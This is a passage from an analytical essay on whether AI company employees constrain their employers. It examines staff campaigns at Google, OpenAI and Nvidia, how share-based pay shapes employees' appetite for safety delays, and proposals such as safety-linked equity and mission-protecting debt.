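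Refusing had also become riskier. In 2018 Google could let one contract lapse and lose little more than the income. In 2026 its leaders had just watched the government try to cut Anthropic off from the military and its suppliers, while OpenAI and Elon Musk's company xAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms. Management therefore had much more to lose by refusing, and the staff would have needed a much stronger threat to change its decision.

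But the April letter, as the press quoted it, contained no threat. The signers appealed to Google's values and warned of damage to its reputation. Google's parent company employs well over 100,000 people, so even 1,000 signatures came from less than 1% of the workforce, compared with 97% at OpenAI in 2023. The signers were more concentrated in the AI division, where about 220 of the original 560 worked, but nobody had asked them to promise to quit.

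### Greg Brockman's political donations

OpenAI's staff helped bring Greg Brockman, the company's president, back to his job in 2023, but by 2026 many of them were unhappy with how he was spending his money. In 2025 he and his wife, Anna, had given $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future supports candidates who favour the AI industry. It campaigns against those who want stricter regulation of AI or limits on new data centres (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*). According to the super PAC, the couple had promised another $25 million for 2026.

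Brockman described the donation as personal. Employees criticised it as an attempt by OpenAI's leadership to block AI regulation, according to Wall Street Journal reporting relayed in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026). In February 2026 the super PAC told the New York Times that the second payment would arrive by the end of March, but it did not. In a May interview, Brockman said that he did not agree with all of the group's spending decisions.

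On 1 June, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, previewed a company blog post for employees, according to *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026), which draws on internal Slack messages. OpenAI publicly distanced itself from the super PAC that month, writing that "No outside political group speaks for OpenAI". Ten days later, Brockman told staff on Slack that he felt terrible that the group had "become so much of a distraction for people here". He wrote that he and his wife had given $25 million so far and had "no plans to donate more at this time".

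He did not announce this publicly, and the New York Times broke the news only on 30 September. Meanwhile, some of his colleagues pledged money to a competing super PAC, the Guardrails Alliance. Stan notes that their combined contribution, announced in July, was to exceed $200,000. That is roughly 1% of what Brockman had already given to Leading the Future.

Lovely's headline credits the employees with forcing Brockman to back down. The Guardrails Alliance credited pressure from inside and outside OpenAI, but as a rival group it has an interest in claiming a victory. Brockman's own message is better evidence that his colleagues' reaction mattered, because he mentioned their reaction himself, months before the story became public, though he was writing to the people he needed to placate.

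Brockman's own doubts may also have influenced him. The payment was already overdue when he wrote to staff, and he had expressed reservations about the group's spending in May, though arguments with colleagues could have caused those doubts. The staff's effect on the super PAC was also limited. The group kept the first $25 million and had another $50 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Brockman's words "at this time" left him free to give again.

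None of these accounts mentions a threat to resign. The campaign was closer to a command than to a refusal, because nobody at OpenAI had to work for the super PAC and the money belonged to the Brockmans. But employees who criticise an executive's politics are exercising the same freedom as the executive who donates, so the campaign would have been a full command only if they had threatened to leave.

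### "Pacing the Frontier"

In late July 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier* (Washenko, 2026, *AI company employees petition US government for regulation*). They asked the US government for tools that could slow AI development if necessary (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). WFTV's *Tech industry workers urge U.S. government to slow pace of A.I. development* (2026) presents the letter as a call to slow down now, which is a stronger demand.

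The letter had support from vice presidents at Meta and Google, so it was hardly a revolt against management. It demanded nothing that a company could grant by itself, so even a company whose staff had all signed could have carried on as before until the government acted. No company appears to have changed a decision because of the letter.

Unlike the other campaigns, the letter was addressed to a public authority. Its signers asked the government to take a power that they did not claim for themselves, and elected officials would have to answer for how it was used. Some critics are unimpressed by such appeals. Scott (2026), in *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, argues that two seemingly contradictory letters from the AI industry point toward the same future. A government brake would leave the companies' owners and executives in place, but it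 would subject them to a decision-maker they do not control, which a letter to Pichai could not do.

### Do leading researchers have to approve their companies' deals?

In *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, an Axios report published in October, Curi (2026) claims that any deal the leading companies strike with the Trump administration, with one another or internationally will also have to "pass muster with their top scientists". The companies need their approval because such scientists are scarce. Competition for staff in 2025 drove the pay packages of the most sought-after researchers into the hundreds of millions of dollars, and an OpenAI investor told Axios that chief executives had to prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep them.

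Researchers and other employees at OpenAI say they helped move the company from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. It recently supported a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a bill in California on independent audits. An OpenAI spokesperson acknowledged a lot of internal debate but attributed the company's positions to what it was seeing in its own technology. According to people close to the companies, executives had also responded to a political backlash against AI and to closer scrutiny of safety incidents. Once they saw some regulation as inevitable, they had good reason to help write it, whatever their staff thought.

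According to Curi, researchers also complicated Anthropic's attempts to reach a deal with the Pentagon after the two clashed. When the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and publicly criticised the company's safety practices, several colleagues still there endorsed his concerns. On the available evidence, neither episode was a veto, since complicating a negotiation falls short of stopping it.

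This influence has irritated some policymakers in Washington, who complain that AI companies oppose a proposal at one point and support it at another. One source close to the administration told Axios that OpenAI was "no longer seen as or acting as a leader in driving policy", and that its researchers had "neutered" it. If that is right, the government is negotiating with executives who cannot commit their own company, and the people who can block an agreement are not part of the talks. But the claim about OpenAI comes from one unnamed person, and officials who wanted a more compliant OpenAI would have reason to make it. A White House official, by contrast, called OpenAI an incredible partner and pointed to the accord it had just signed with the president.

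Executives at OpenAI and Anthropic now seem to have to consider how their leading researchers will react, and they sometimes change their plans as a result. But the broader claim that deals must satisfy the top scientists is too strong. Google signed its Pentagon contract against the wishes of many senior staff and kept it as people left. OpenAI signed its contract first and amended it later. The day before the Axios report appeared, it also dismissed three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information.

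### The cases compared

The table includes the 2023 revolt for comparison. Several campaigns fit neither "refusal" nor "command" exactly, because the staff asked for something without refusing work or threatening to leave.

| Case | Refusal or command | Direction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Project Maven (2018) | Close to a refusal | Towards caution | Google let the contract lapse, but dropped its weapons pledge in 2025 |
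| Google walkout over harassment (2018) | Neither: a one-day strike over working conditions | Other | Google ended forced arbitration for full-time staff |
| OpenAI, Altman's dismissal (2023) | Command | Towards a leader | The board reinstated him |
| OpenAI, Pentagon contract (2026) | Close to a refusal | Towards caution | OpenAI kept the deal and added a limit on surveillance, with customers also protesting |
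| Google, classified work (2026) | Close to a refusal | Towards caution | Google signed, and some staff resigned |
| OpenAI, Brockman's donations (2026) | Close to a command, with no reported threat to leave | Towards caution | He withheld $25 million, perhaps partly because of his own doubts |
| OpenAI, state AI bills (2026) | Close to a command, with no reported threat to leave | Towards caution | OpenAI supported two bills, but the cause is disputed |
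| *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) | Neither: a request to the government | Towards caution | No known change in a company's decisions |

This list can't be used to calculate a success rate because it contains only disputes that reached the press. Executives sometimes drop a plan because they expect their staff to object, and outsiders may never hear of it. Failed complaints are also easy to miss, and smaller ones may go unreported. More than 1,000 Amazon employees signed a letter in 2025 that warned of "staggering damage to democracy, our jobs, and the earth" from the company's AI (Paoli, 2025, *More than 1,000 Amazon employees sign open letter*). The letter made the news because of its size, and no clear result is on record.

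The cases are also not independent. Four of the eight concern OpenAI and three Google. The two military disputes of 2026 grew out of the same confrontation between Anthropic and the Pentagon, and OpenAI's decision to sign made it easier for Google to do the same.

In the direction column, "towards caution" describes what the employees wanted, and the result would not necessarily have been safer. Someone who thinks a democratic government should decide how its armed forces use a lawful technology could see the Google letter as an attempt by private employees to make public policy. No case is marked "towards commerce", though many critics would put the 2023 revolt in that category. The lack of that label proves little, because staff who want faster growth usually agree with management and have no need to write an open letter.

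But even a small sample can disprove a general claim. The Google and OpenAI campaigns are hard to reconcile with the view that AI employees only push for profit, since many of them opposed lucrative contracts or supported regulation their employers had resisted. The classified deal at Google refutes the idea that staff can stop whatever they strongly oppose. The sample only weakly supports the view that the threat to leave is what counts. The only campaign with a mass threat to resign won its main demands within days, but it also had a popular leader to rally around and an outside employer ready to hire everyone.

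None of these campaigns stopped a company from training or releasing an AI model. The staff fought over customers, politics, working conditions and who should be in charge, so these cases don't directly show whether employees would block a dangerous system their own company wanted to launch.

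## Does owning shares turn employees against caution?

AI companies pay their staff partly in shares, so an employee who helps block a profitable AI model may make herself poorer. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* distrusts employee power largely because of this incentive.

### How AI companies pay in shares

AI companies usually grant equity as stock options or restricted stock units. A stock option lets an employee buy a share later at a price fixed when the option is granted, called the exercise price, so the option gains value as the share price rises above that price. A restricted stock unit is a promise of the share itself. Grants normally vest over several years, meaning employees earn them in instalments and lose the unvested part if they leave.

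A private company's shares have no public market, so its employees can own valuable shares and still be short of cash. In a tender offer, investors or the company itself buy shares from staff at a set price. In a flotation, or initial public offering, the company lists its shares on a stock exchange, and insiders typically have to wait three to six months after the listing before they can sell.

OpenAI's staff were expecting a tender offer when the board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023. The offer closed the following February at a price that valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion at the previous year's sale. *Amoral Drift* says that the value of employees' equity had increased by nearly 300%, but a rise from $29 billion to $80 billion is about 176%. The larger figure may have come from the new valuation being 2.76 times the old one. Even 176% overstates the gain on each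 share if OpenAI issued new shares between the two sales, because a valuation covers all shares. The correction barely weakens the argument, since a holding that nearly triples in about a year is a powerful incentive.

OpenAI's valuation has since risen much further, as the tender offers listed by Walter, in *OpenAI-Aktie* (2026), show.

| Share sale at OpenAI | Valuation | Multiple of the 2023 figure |
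|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $29 billion | 1 |
| February 2024 | $80 billion | 2.8 |
| November 2024 | $157 billion | 5.4 |
| October 2025 | $500 billion | 17 |
| August 2026 | $852 billion | 29 |

Current and former OpenAI staff sold $1.5 billion of shares in November 2024, $6.6 billion in October 2025 and about $7 billion in August 2026. OpenAI bought the last batch itself, whereas it had previously asked investors such as Thrive Capital and SoftBank to buy, according to Mint's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion ahead of potential IPO*. The company has also filed confidentially to go public, possibly in 2027.

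Anthropic floated first, on 19 November 2026, at $83 a share and a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Its prospectus describes the staff's holdings in unusual detail. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* reports that on 30 June the outstanding stock options were worth $98.2 billion more than it would cost to exercise them, and that about half of that had vested. The average exercise price was $2.89, so a typical option gave its holder a gain of about $80 at the flotation price.

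The prospectus does not break these sums down by person. Hill.com, a marketplace for shares in private companies, estimated that about 5,100 of Anthropic's 5,300 employees each held more than $1 million, including about 2,800 with more than $10 million and nearly 600 with more than $100 million, according to Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall*. Weinberg's *Anthropic's IPO turns tech researchers into overnight millionaires* describes a New York Times analysis which found that an employee who received options on $1 million of stock in 2024 would on average have about $66 million once the options vested. The share price therefore affects many employees' wealth far more than their salary does.

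### The superstakeholder argument

*Amoral Drift* takes its title from a theory by Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales about how listed companies lose their social commitments. Suppose a bidder offers to buy a company and raise its profits by letting it pollute. A shareholder who dislikes pollution may still sell, because her few shares are unlikely to decide the outcome and she feels little responsibility for it. Directors who want to keep control anticipate such bids and drop the costly commitments themselves. Many directors also believe, wrongly in Hart and Zingales's view, that they have a duty to maximise share value.

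The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic guarded against this danger by limiting shareholders' control. OpenAI put a nonprofit board in charge, and Anthropic gave a trust the power to appoint most of its directors. But both companies still needed scarce engineers and enormous amounts of computing power, and they could not pay for all of it in cash. Banks are reluctant to lend to start-ups with uncertain prospects, so the companies paid for some of it with equity.

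This turned employees and suppliers into what *Amoral Drift* calls superstakeholders. They gain when the company grows, as ordinary investors do, but they can also cripple it by withdrawing something it cannot replace, such as an engineer's skills or, in Microsoft's case, computing power. Limits on shareholders' power to vote and sue don't remove that threat, so pressure for profit returns through employees and suppliers, whom the company's structure was never designed to restrain.

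Equity also changes how much risk employees want the company to take. An employee paid only a salary gains little if a gamble succeeds and may lose her job if it fails, so she has reason to prefer stability. If she also owns shares, she gains a lot when the gamble succeeds. AI engineers have less to fear from a failed gamble than most workers, since they can quickly find another job.

*Amoral Drift* presents the revolt at OpenAI as an example of this process, but describes its account as speculative. The staff did have money at risk. After the dismissal, outside investors were withdrawing from the planned share sale and considering valuing the equity at zero. But the threat of collapse put salaries at risk too, so employees with no equity would also have had a reason to sign the letter. The theory predicts such a revolt, but one would also expect it from people who simply wanted to keep their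 jobs and colleagues.

Hart and Zingales's theory is also hard to apply to an indispensable engineer. In their account, well-meaning shareholders let the company drift because each of them is too unimportant to feel responsible. The engineer knows that her departure could change what the company does, so the scarce skills that give her leverage may also make her feel more responsible for the result.

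### What a delay would cost an engineer

An invented example shows how strong the financial pull could be. An engineer holds $4 million in shares of her company, which is about to launch a model that she thinks might cause a disaster. Delaying the launch for more safety work would cut the value of her shares by a quarter, to $3 million. For simplicity, assume the delay would remove the danger completely and a disaster would make the shares worthless.

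Let *q* be the probability of disaster if the company launches now, and *L* what the disaster would cost her apart from the shares, expressed in dollars. A delay costs her $1 million for certain, and a launch exposes her to a loss of $4 million plus *L* with probability *q*. She is better off with the delay when

*q × ($4 million + L) > $1 million*

If she considers only her shares, *L* is zero and she supports the delay only if the risk of disaster exceeds 25%. If she also values the harm to herself, including the danger to her life, at $16 million, the threshold falls to 1 ÷ 20, or 5%.

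A member of the public faces the same harm but owns no shares. In a delay, he loses only the use of the new model for a while, which might be worth $1,000 to him. He is better off with a delay if the risk exceeds $1,000 ÷ $16 million, which is 1 in 16,000. At any risk between that figure and 5%, a delay is better for him but worse for the employee.

The engineer may also care about other people. Suppose the disaster would do the same $16 million of harm to each of 1,000 strangers, and she weighs a stranger's loss at a hundredth of her own. This adds $160 million to the harm she counts from the disaster.

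| Who is deciding | Cost of the delay | Cost of a disaster | Risk needed to favour delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer, counting only her shares | $1 million | $4 million | 25% |
| Engineer, counting her own safety too | $1 million | $20 million | 5% |
| Engineer who also cares slightly about strangers | $1 million | $180 million | about 0.6% |
| Member of the public without shares | $1,000 | $16 million | about 0.006% |

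If the true risk is 1%, a self-interested engineer opposes the delay and a mildly altruistic one supports it. When a disaster would hurt many people, even a little concern for them can outweigh a million dollars, so a large shareholding does not determine what an engineer will do. It does make her less cautious than someone with the same concern for others and no shares.

The calculation treats *q* as known, but she has to estimate it, and people who stand to lose $1 million from a high estimate may find reasons to make a low one. She may also know far more about the model than the public does, but that expertise comes from the same job as her financial interest, so it is hard to have the expertise without the interest.

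The figure also varies among members of the public. A patient waiting for a drug that the model might help discover would put the cost of delay well above $1,000 and might accept more risk than the engineer.

### Do shareholding employees behave this way?

The protests against military contracts are limited evidence that employees will oppose their own financial interests, because the sums were so small relative to the companies. The Pentagon agreements of 2025 were worth up to $200 million each, about 0.02% of OpenAI's $852 billion valuation. If cancelling its contract had reduced that valuation by the full $200 million, an engineer with $4 million in shares would have lost about $940. The contract itself therefore gave staff little financial reason to stay silent, although retaliation by the government could have cost a company much more, as Anthropic discovered.

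"Pacing the Frontier", the employees' letter, asked the US government for ways to slow AI development, which could be much more expensive for shareholders. Most of the signers presumably owned shares or expected to. But shareholders lose less from a slowdown that binds every company than from one that binds only their own, because their company doesn't fall behind its competitors. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi reads Anthropic's prospectus as taking a similar position by ruling out a slowdown by Anthropic alone. The letter suggests that owning shares does not stop people from supporting caution, at least when competitors would have to be cautious too.

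Anthropic's staff also turned down extraordinary offers from Meta in 2025. Amodei said that some would not even talk to Mark Zuckerberg, and that Meta was trying to buy "something that cannot be bought", meaning alignment with the mission. Mint's *Anthropic’s quiet edge in the AI talent war* reported that Zuckerberg had hired at least two of the company's employees by that August. The account of the refusals comes from Amodei, who as chief executive has a reason to flatter his staff. Anthropic was worth $170 billion at the time, and its valuation grew almost ninefold before the end of 2026, so loyalty to the mission and a correct guess about the share price would both have led employees to stay.

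Anthropic tries to find out whether job candidates would put safety ahead of the value of their shares. Interviewers ask how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic IPO Could Make Hundreds Of Employees Millionaires*, relaying reporting by Axios and Fortune. The question is relevant, but a candidate who wants the job can guess the answer the company wants. Someone who described the process anonymously online admitted that they would not be happy, though nobody has verified that account.

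It is hard to predict from research on ordinary companies whether owning shares would make AI employees less cautious. Faleye, Mehrotra and Morck (2006), in *When Labor Has a Voice in Corporate Governance*, found that listed companies in which employees had substantial voting power through their shares took fewer risks and grew more slowly than others. This is probably because workers use their votes to protect their wages and jobs as well as their shares. AI engineers have less need to protect their wages and jobs, because their shares can be worth many years' salary and other employers want to hire them.

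Options seem to have a different effect. Chang, Fu, Low and colleagues (2015), in *Non-executive employee stock options and corporate innovation*, linked options for ordinary employees to more innovation and attributed this mainly to a greater willingness to take risks. An option holder shares in a large success but cannot lose more than the option. This reasoning applies best to options with an exercise price near the current share price. At Anthropic, where the average exercise price was $2.89, a fall in the share price costs the holder of an old option almost as much as it costs a shareholder.

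Both studies concern commercial risk, and employees who worry about bankruptcy may still tolerate a product that harms the public if the company survives. A third study bears more directly on whether equity keeps employees quiet. In *Rank and File Employees and the Discovery of Misreporting*, Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016) found that companies accused of misreporting their finances had granted more options to ordinary staff while the misreporting went on. Among those companies, the ones that granted more were less likely to face whistleblower allegations. This is a correlation, but it is consistent with employees keeping quiet to protect the share price.

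### OpenAI's exit agreements

A company can also use equity to silence people directly. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in the Vox article *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign, or who later broke the agreement, could lose their vested equity.

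Altman responded that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the provision should not have been in the documents. He said he had not known about it and was embarrassed. OpenAI then told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity and released them from the promise unless it was mutual.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly, refused to sign the agreement. By his own account, the equity he expected to lose made up about 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI later changed its policy and let him keep it, but he could not have known that when he refused. His example shows that equity does not determine what everyone will do. It provides little evidence of how common such people are, because anyone who signed and kept the agreement could not publicly explain why.

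The engineer's incentive to keep quiet depends on how speaking up would affect the share price. Under these OpenAI agreements, a former employee could lose her equity even for criticism that had no effect on the price. The threat applied to people who had left, who are otherwise the freest to speak. A board or regulator that heard only from those who had signed would have had a badly distorted picture of the company.

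### Does cashing out free people to dissent?

Selling shares reduces an employee's financial stake in the company's next decision. If the engineer sells half her shares before the proposed delay, the delay costs her $500,000 instead of $1 million. If her personal harm is still valued at $16 million, she supports the delay once the risk reaches about 2.8%, rather than 5%. The sale also gives her $2 million before tax, so she can go without a salary for years if she resigns in protest.

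Unvested shares, by contrast, discourage an employee from leaving. If much of her grant has not vested, she loses that part by resigning, however much she has already sold. Andrew Benson, the founder of Hill.com, told CNN that Anthropic had very few departures because staff knew what they would miss by going, according to Antena 3's *Aproape toți angajații Anthropic sunt acum milionari*. Under the leverage condition, equity can therefore weaken an employee veto as well as bias it, because employees with unvested shares are less likely to carry out a threat to resign unless the next employer makes up the loss.

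Anthropic has gradually given its staff more chances to sell their shares. A May 2025 buyback let employees with at least two years' service sell up to 20% of their shares, up to a limit of $2 million per person, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. A tender offer in April 2026 paid out about $4.66 billion. When the company went public, it let non-founder staff sell up to 10% of their shares on the first day instead of waiting out a normal lock-up.

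A chance to cash out does not reduce the staff's financial interest in growth if the most optimistic among them keep their shares. Not all staff sold in the 2026 sale. Investors had wanted to buy $5 billion to $6 billion of shares, and some staff may have held back in the hope of a better price after the flotation, according to 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026), which cites The Information. Waiting would have been the right choice, because the tender offer paid $25.91 a share, less than a third of the flotation price seven months later.

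The flotation gives many employees the means to dissent, but until they can sell the rest of their shares, they also have a strong reason to avoid bad news. Someone with $10 million in shares could raise $1 million before tax by selling some on the first day, which is enough to make resigning affordable. Most of her wealth would still depend on the share price. She could sell more in stages, many of them linked to the company's financial results, and Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* shows releases continuing after the results for the second quarter of 2027.

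Benson observed that joining early affects an employee's wealth more than rank does, so a junior employee who arrived in 2023 may well be richer than a manager hired in 2026, and better able to afford dissent. The manager probably has more influence over a launch and more unvested equity to lose.

OpenAI's history is compatible with the idea that employees dissent more readily once they can sell their shares. Its staff sold $6.6 billion of shares in October 2025, and over the following year employees protested against the Pentagon contract and the company president's political donations. But those protests had other obvious causes, and no one has shown that the protesters had sold shares.

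Amodei reportedly worries that large financial rewards could make it harder to keep employees who are committed to the mission. This is almost the reverse of the superstakeholder problem. If the most conscientious employees become rich enough to leave, the company may lose the staff most likely to object from inside, and their replacements will have new share grants but little wealth from earlier ones.

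### Tying pay to safety

*Amoral Drift* suggests changing what the equity rewards. Some companies already give executives performance share units, which convert after about three years into a number of shares that depends on results. An AI company could give its staff more shares if it met its safety goals and fewer if accidents occurred.

If a delay cuts the share price by a quarter, the engineer in the example needs a third more shares to be as well off as before. A bonus of 5% or 10% more shares would leave most of her loss uncovered. Giving the whole staff a third more shares would also dilute the other shareholders' stakes while the delay was already costing them money.

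Someone would have to measure safety, and that person would control much of everyone's pay. *Amoral Drift* prefers an outside referee, similar to Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, to a board that might itself drift towards profit. But even an honest referee depends on information from the staff, and employees who lose shares after every recorded accident have a reason not to record accidents. A badly designed bonus could therefore make a company look safer while making it more dangerous.

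The delay between work and harm is harder to fix. A company can detect some failures, such as bias or copyright violations, soon enough to adjust a three-year award. But the worst harms might appear long after the award has paid out, and few recruits would accept a job if they had to wait twenty years for their pay.

### Debt that penalises abandoning the mission

The other proposal uses debt to make all shareholders lose money if the company drifts from its mission. A company does not have to repay a "corporate social responsibility bond" if it meets agreed social goals. "Flexible low yield paper", or FLY paper, is low-interest debt that turns into shares if the founders abandon the mission, which dilutes the existing shareholders. Either would raise money that a start-up could use to pay its staff in cash, so fewer of them would become superstakeholders.

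These instruments would have to be very large. Suppose that OpenAI, valued at $852 billion, faced a delay that would reduce its value by a quarter. To make shareholders indifferent between delaying and launching recklessly, a social responsibility bond would have to require repayment of about $213 billion if the company launched recklessly. That is more than the roughly $180 billion that OpenAI had ever raised, by Walter's count. FLY paper would have to give its holders about a quarter of the company. Smaller instruments could still change a close decision, but they would not offset the temptation in this example.

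Few investors would want to buy such debt. The buyer of a social responsibility bond loses her money if the company behaves well, so she is in effect making a donation. *Amoral Drift* regards this shortage of public-spirited capital as the main obstacle, and points out that OpenAI said donations and capped profits could not meet its costs. Holders of FLY paper receive shares when the company abandons its mission, so those who care mainly about money might welcome that outcome. Lenders and the company would also need to agree in advance on what counts as abandoning a mission as broad as benefiting humanity.

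Anthropic has instead encouraged staff to give shares to charity. Those hired before 17 May 2024 can pledge up to half of their vested shares, and the company adds three shares for each one pledged. Those hired later can pledge up to a quarter, with a one-for-one match. Anthropic also has a special class of employee shares, which carry votes on a few matters but no right to profits. According to thezvi, the number of votes an employee has in this class depends almost entirely on how much she has pledged.

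Pledging removes a personal reason to want a higher share price, but it can create a charitable one. If the engineer had been hired early and pledged half of her $4 million, the match would bring the charity's total to $8 million. A delay that cut the share price by a quarter would then cost her $500,000 and the charity $2 million. If she believes that her donations save lives, she could find the delay harder to accept than she would have before pledging, and she would not feel selfish opposing it.

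All of these schemes also have to compete with ordinary pay. An engineer who doubts the warnings about AI can join a rival that offers shares with no safety conditions, and an investor who doubts them can invest there too. *Amoral Drift* therefore concludes that citizens who consider AI a serious threat should not leave the problem to private arrangements.

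## Do employees judge for themselves or follow their leaders?

A large staff majority is persuasive partly because so many people seem to have reached the same conclusion. Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, shows how much depends on whether they reached it independently. Suppose 101 employees each have a 60% chance of judging a dispute correctly. If they judge independently, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If they all copy a chief executive whose judgement is only as good as theirs, the majority will be right 60% of the time.

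Shares give most AI employees a common interest. Staff may also be devoted to a founder, or sign a letter because colleagues can see who hasn't signed. A company may also have hired and kept mainly people who agree with its leaders. These influences were hard to tell apart at OpenAI in 2023. Three years later, a second company lost and regained its chief executive under rather different conditions.

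### Nvidia in November 2026

Jensen Huang co-founded Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, in 1993 and ran it for 33 years. On 8 November 2026 he emailed employees to say he had been unfaithful to his wife. News reports had linked him to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company accused of passing Nvidia chips to China. US officials suspected her of working for Chinese intelligence. Megaspeed denies the chip accusation, the Chinese government denies the spying accusation, and prosecutors have not charged her. Further reports alleged that Huang had also had a relationship with a subordinate. The board accepted his resignation on 11 November and announced it the next day, according to International Business Times' *Trump Reportedly Joined NVIDIA Board Call*. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, became interim chief executive.

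Many employees had expected the board to finish investigating first. Before Huang resigned, a longtime engineer had posted in an internal suggestion box, asking the directors to share their findings with staff and formally ask them whether Huang should stay. The post drew more than 1,600 comments, most supporting Huang, according to WIRED reporting cited in NDTV Profit's *1,600 Nvidia Employees Rally Behind Jensen Huang*.

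An anonymous Nvidia employee also posted an open letter, "Stand With Jensen". The signers wanted Huang reinstated while an independent investigation established the facts. They also wanted to know the investigation's scope and timetable, and the evidence behind the board's concerns. The Indian Express' *Inside the Elon Musk-backed petition seeking Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia* reports that they acknowledged having no access to the board's private deliberations. Unlike OpenAI's staff in 2023, they did not ask the directors to resign.

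The organisers eventually counted more than 200,000 names, including about 10,000 from people who said they worked at Nvidia, according to Observer. Those 10,000 would be roughly 24% of Nvidia's workforce, based on the total of about 42,000 in Financial Express' *Bring Jensen back*. The website did not check anyone's identity, and some people listed on it said they had not signed. In a separate letter, Nader Khalil, a director of developer technology, warned the board and Huang's roughly 60 direct reports that "irreplaceable talent" was thinking of leaving, according to the Wall Street Journal's account in Hindustan Times' *Nvidia Board Warned of ‘Irreplaceable’ Talent Loss in Employee Letter*.

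Investors also applied pressure, though more politely. Brad Gerstner of Altimeter Capital and Gavin Baker of Atreides Management, whose firms together held about $2.13 billion of Nvidia stock, asked for a slow search that left room for Huang to return. They accepted that the decision was "the Board's prerogative".

On 17 November Harvey Jones, the board's chair, told investors that the directors did not intend to reinstate Huang. Kress repeated this on television, and the next day senior leaders joined her on stage at a staff meeting to show that the company was moving on.

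Before the end of the week, however, directors were privately telling the White House that they were serious about bringing Huang back. CBS News' *Inside Trump's effort to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's CEO* reports that President Trump wanted Huang to return and worried about what a collapse in Nvidia's value would do to the economy. Over the weekend, he and Vice President JD Vance spoke repeatedly with Huang, the directors and their lawyers. The directors received assurances that Huang was not the target of a Justice Department investigation and that the administration would not object to his return. On Sunday 22 November they met Huang for hours, then voted unanimously to reinstate him.

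Nvidia announced the decision on 23 November. The board said it was satisfied with Huang's candour and, after "input from senior levels of the United States government", confident that he posed no national security risk. It would continue to investigate whether a foreign intelligence service had targeted him.

### How much did Nvidia's staff matter?

The order of events suggests that the staff were not decisive. By the morning of 16 November, 8,583 self-described employees had signed the open letter, most of the eventual total. The board still refused to reinstate Huang the next day. The biggest known change between that refusal and the vote five days later was the government's involvement.

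Trump told CNBC that "the board decided to do what we wanted to do", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Nvidia's board was no match for Trump or Jensen Huang's backers*. He likes to take credit, but Nvidia's own announcement confirms that the government's views influenced the directors. Mint, citing Bloomberg, reports that the plan came together within hours on Sunday, without Kress or other top executives. If the board had mainly feared a walkout, it would presumably have consulted the executives who knew who was about to leave.

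Nvidia's staff also lacked the leverage that OpenAI's staff had. The signers did not promise to resign, about three-quarters of the workforce did not sign, and no employer had offered to hire them all. One robotics engineer publicly announced that he was leaving over Huang's departure, but there were no reports of an exodus.

A more threatening letter that circulated was a forgery. It appeared on X on 12 November with the names of several senior Nvidia executives, who would supposedly leave for a SpaceX project under Huang and Elon Musk unless the whole board resigned. It was a near-copy of the letter OpenAI's employees wrote in 2023, with the names changed, according to International Business Times' *Elon Musk Joins 130,000 Petition Signers Demanding Jensen Huang Return*. Bryan Catanzaro, an Nvidia vice president whose name was on it, called it "obviously fake". The Standard, a Hong Kong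 newspaper, nevertheless reported it as a real letter from hundreds of employees and repeated its promise that Musk had jobs for everyone.

Employees may still have helped Huang indirectly. Khalil's warning and the petition added to fears of a brain drain when investors were already alarmed. Nvidia had lost about $1 trillion in market value since the allegations surfaced, and its shares rose by roughly a third on the morning of Huang's return. But The Korea Times' *A handshake with Jensen* reports that Musk, investors and other executives led the public campaign, and that several of them had close ties to Trump. The staff probably had only a minor influence on the board. Their other requests were less successful, and the announcement of Huang's return disclosed none of the evidence they had asked to see.

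### Devotion to a founder

Many of Nvidia's employees sincerely admired Huang. In August 2023 the job forum Blind asked workers whether they approved of their chief executive's performance. The answers were anonymous, so employees could not have used them to impress Huang. At Nvidia 96% approved, compared with an average of 32% across 103 chief executives and 26% for Google's Sundar Pichai, according to The San Francisco Standard's *These are the most-despised tech CEOs in the Bay Area* (2023).

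The poll is less useful for judging whether he should have survived the scandal, because it was taken three years earlier, when Nvidia's share price had more than tripled since January, and it was about his performance. Someone can think a chief executive is brilliant at selling chips and still want him removed if he has exposed the company to a foreign intelligence service.

Devotion makes those two judgements harder to separate. A former employee told CNBC that Huang was "almost like a demigod" to some engineers, according to Hindustan Times' *Colette Kress's leadership under strain as 10,000 ‘employees’ seek Jensen Huang's return*. One anonymous comment on the suggestion-box post read, "If you believe in the mission, bring back THE boss". On that view, removing Huang could never be good for Nvidia, so evidence against him hardly matters.

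Other supporters were more careful. One employee wrote in a companywide email that they stood by Huang out of fairness, not because they thought anyone infallible. The open letter likewise allowed the board to keep him out if it provided "compelling evidence" that his removal was in Nvidia's interest. Catanzaro said he was "grief-stricken" that Huang had gone, but that he would not have signed the circulating letter even if it had been real. He supported the board and Kress. So employees who are fond of a founder do not always side with him, though few of Catanzaro's colleagues publicly took his position.

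### The pressure of a public list

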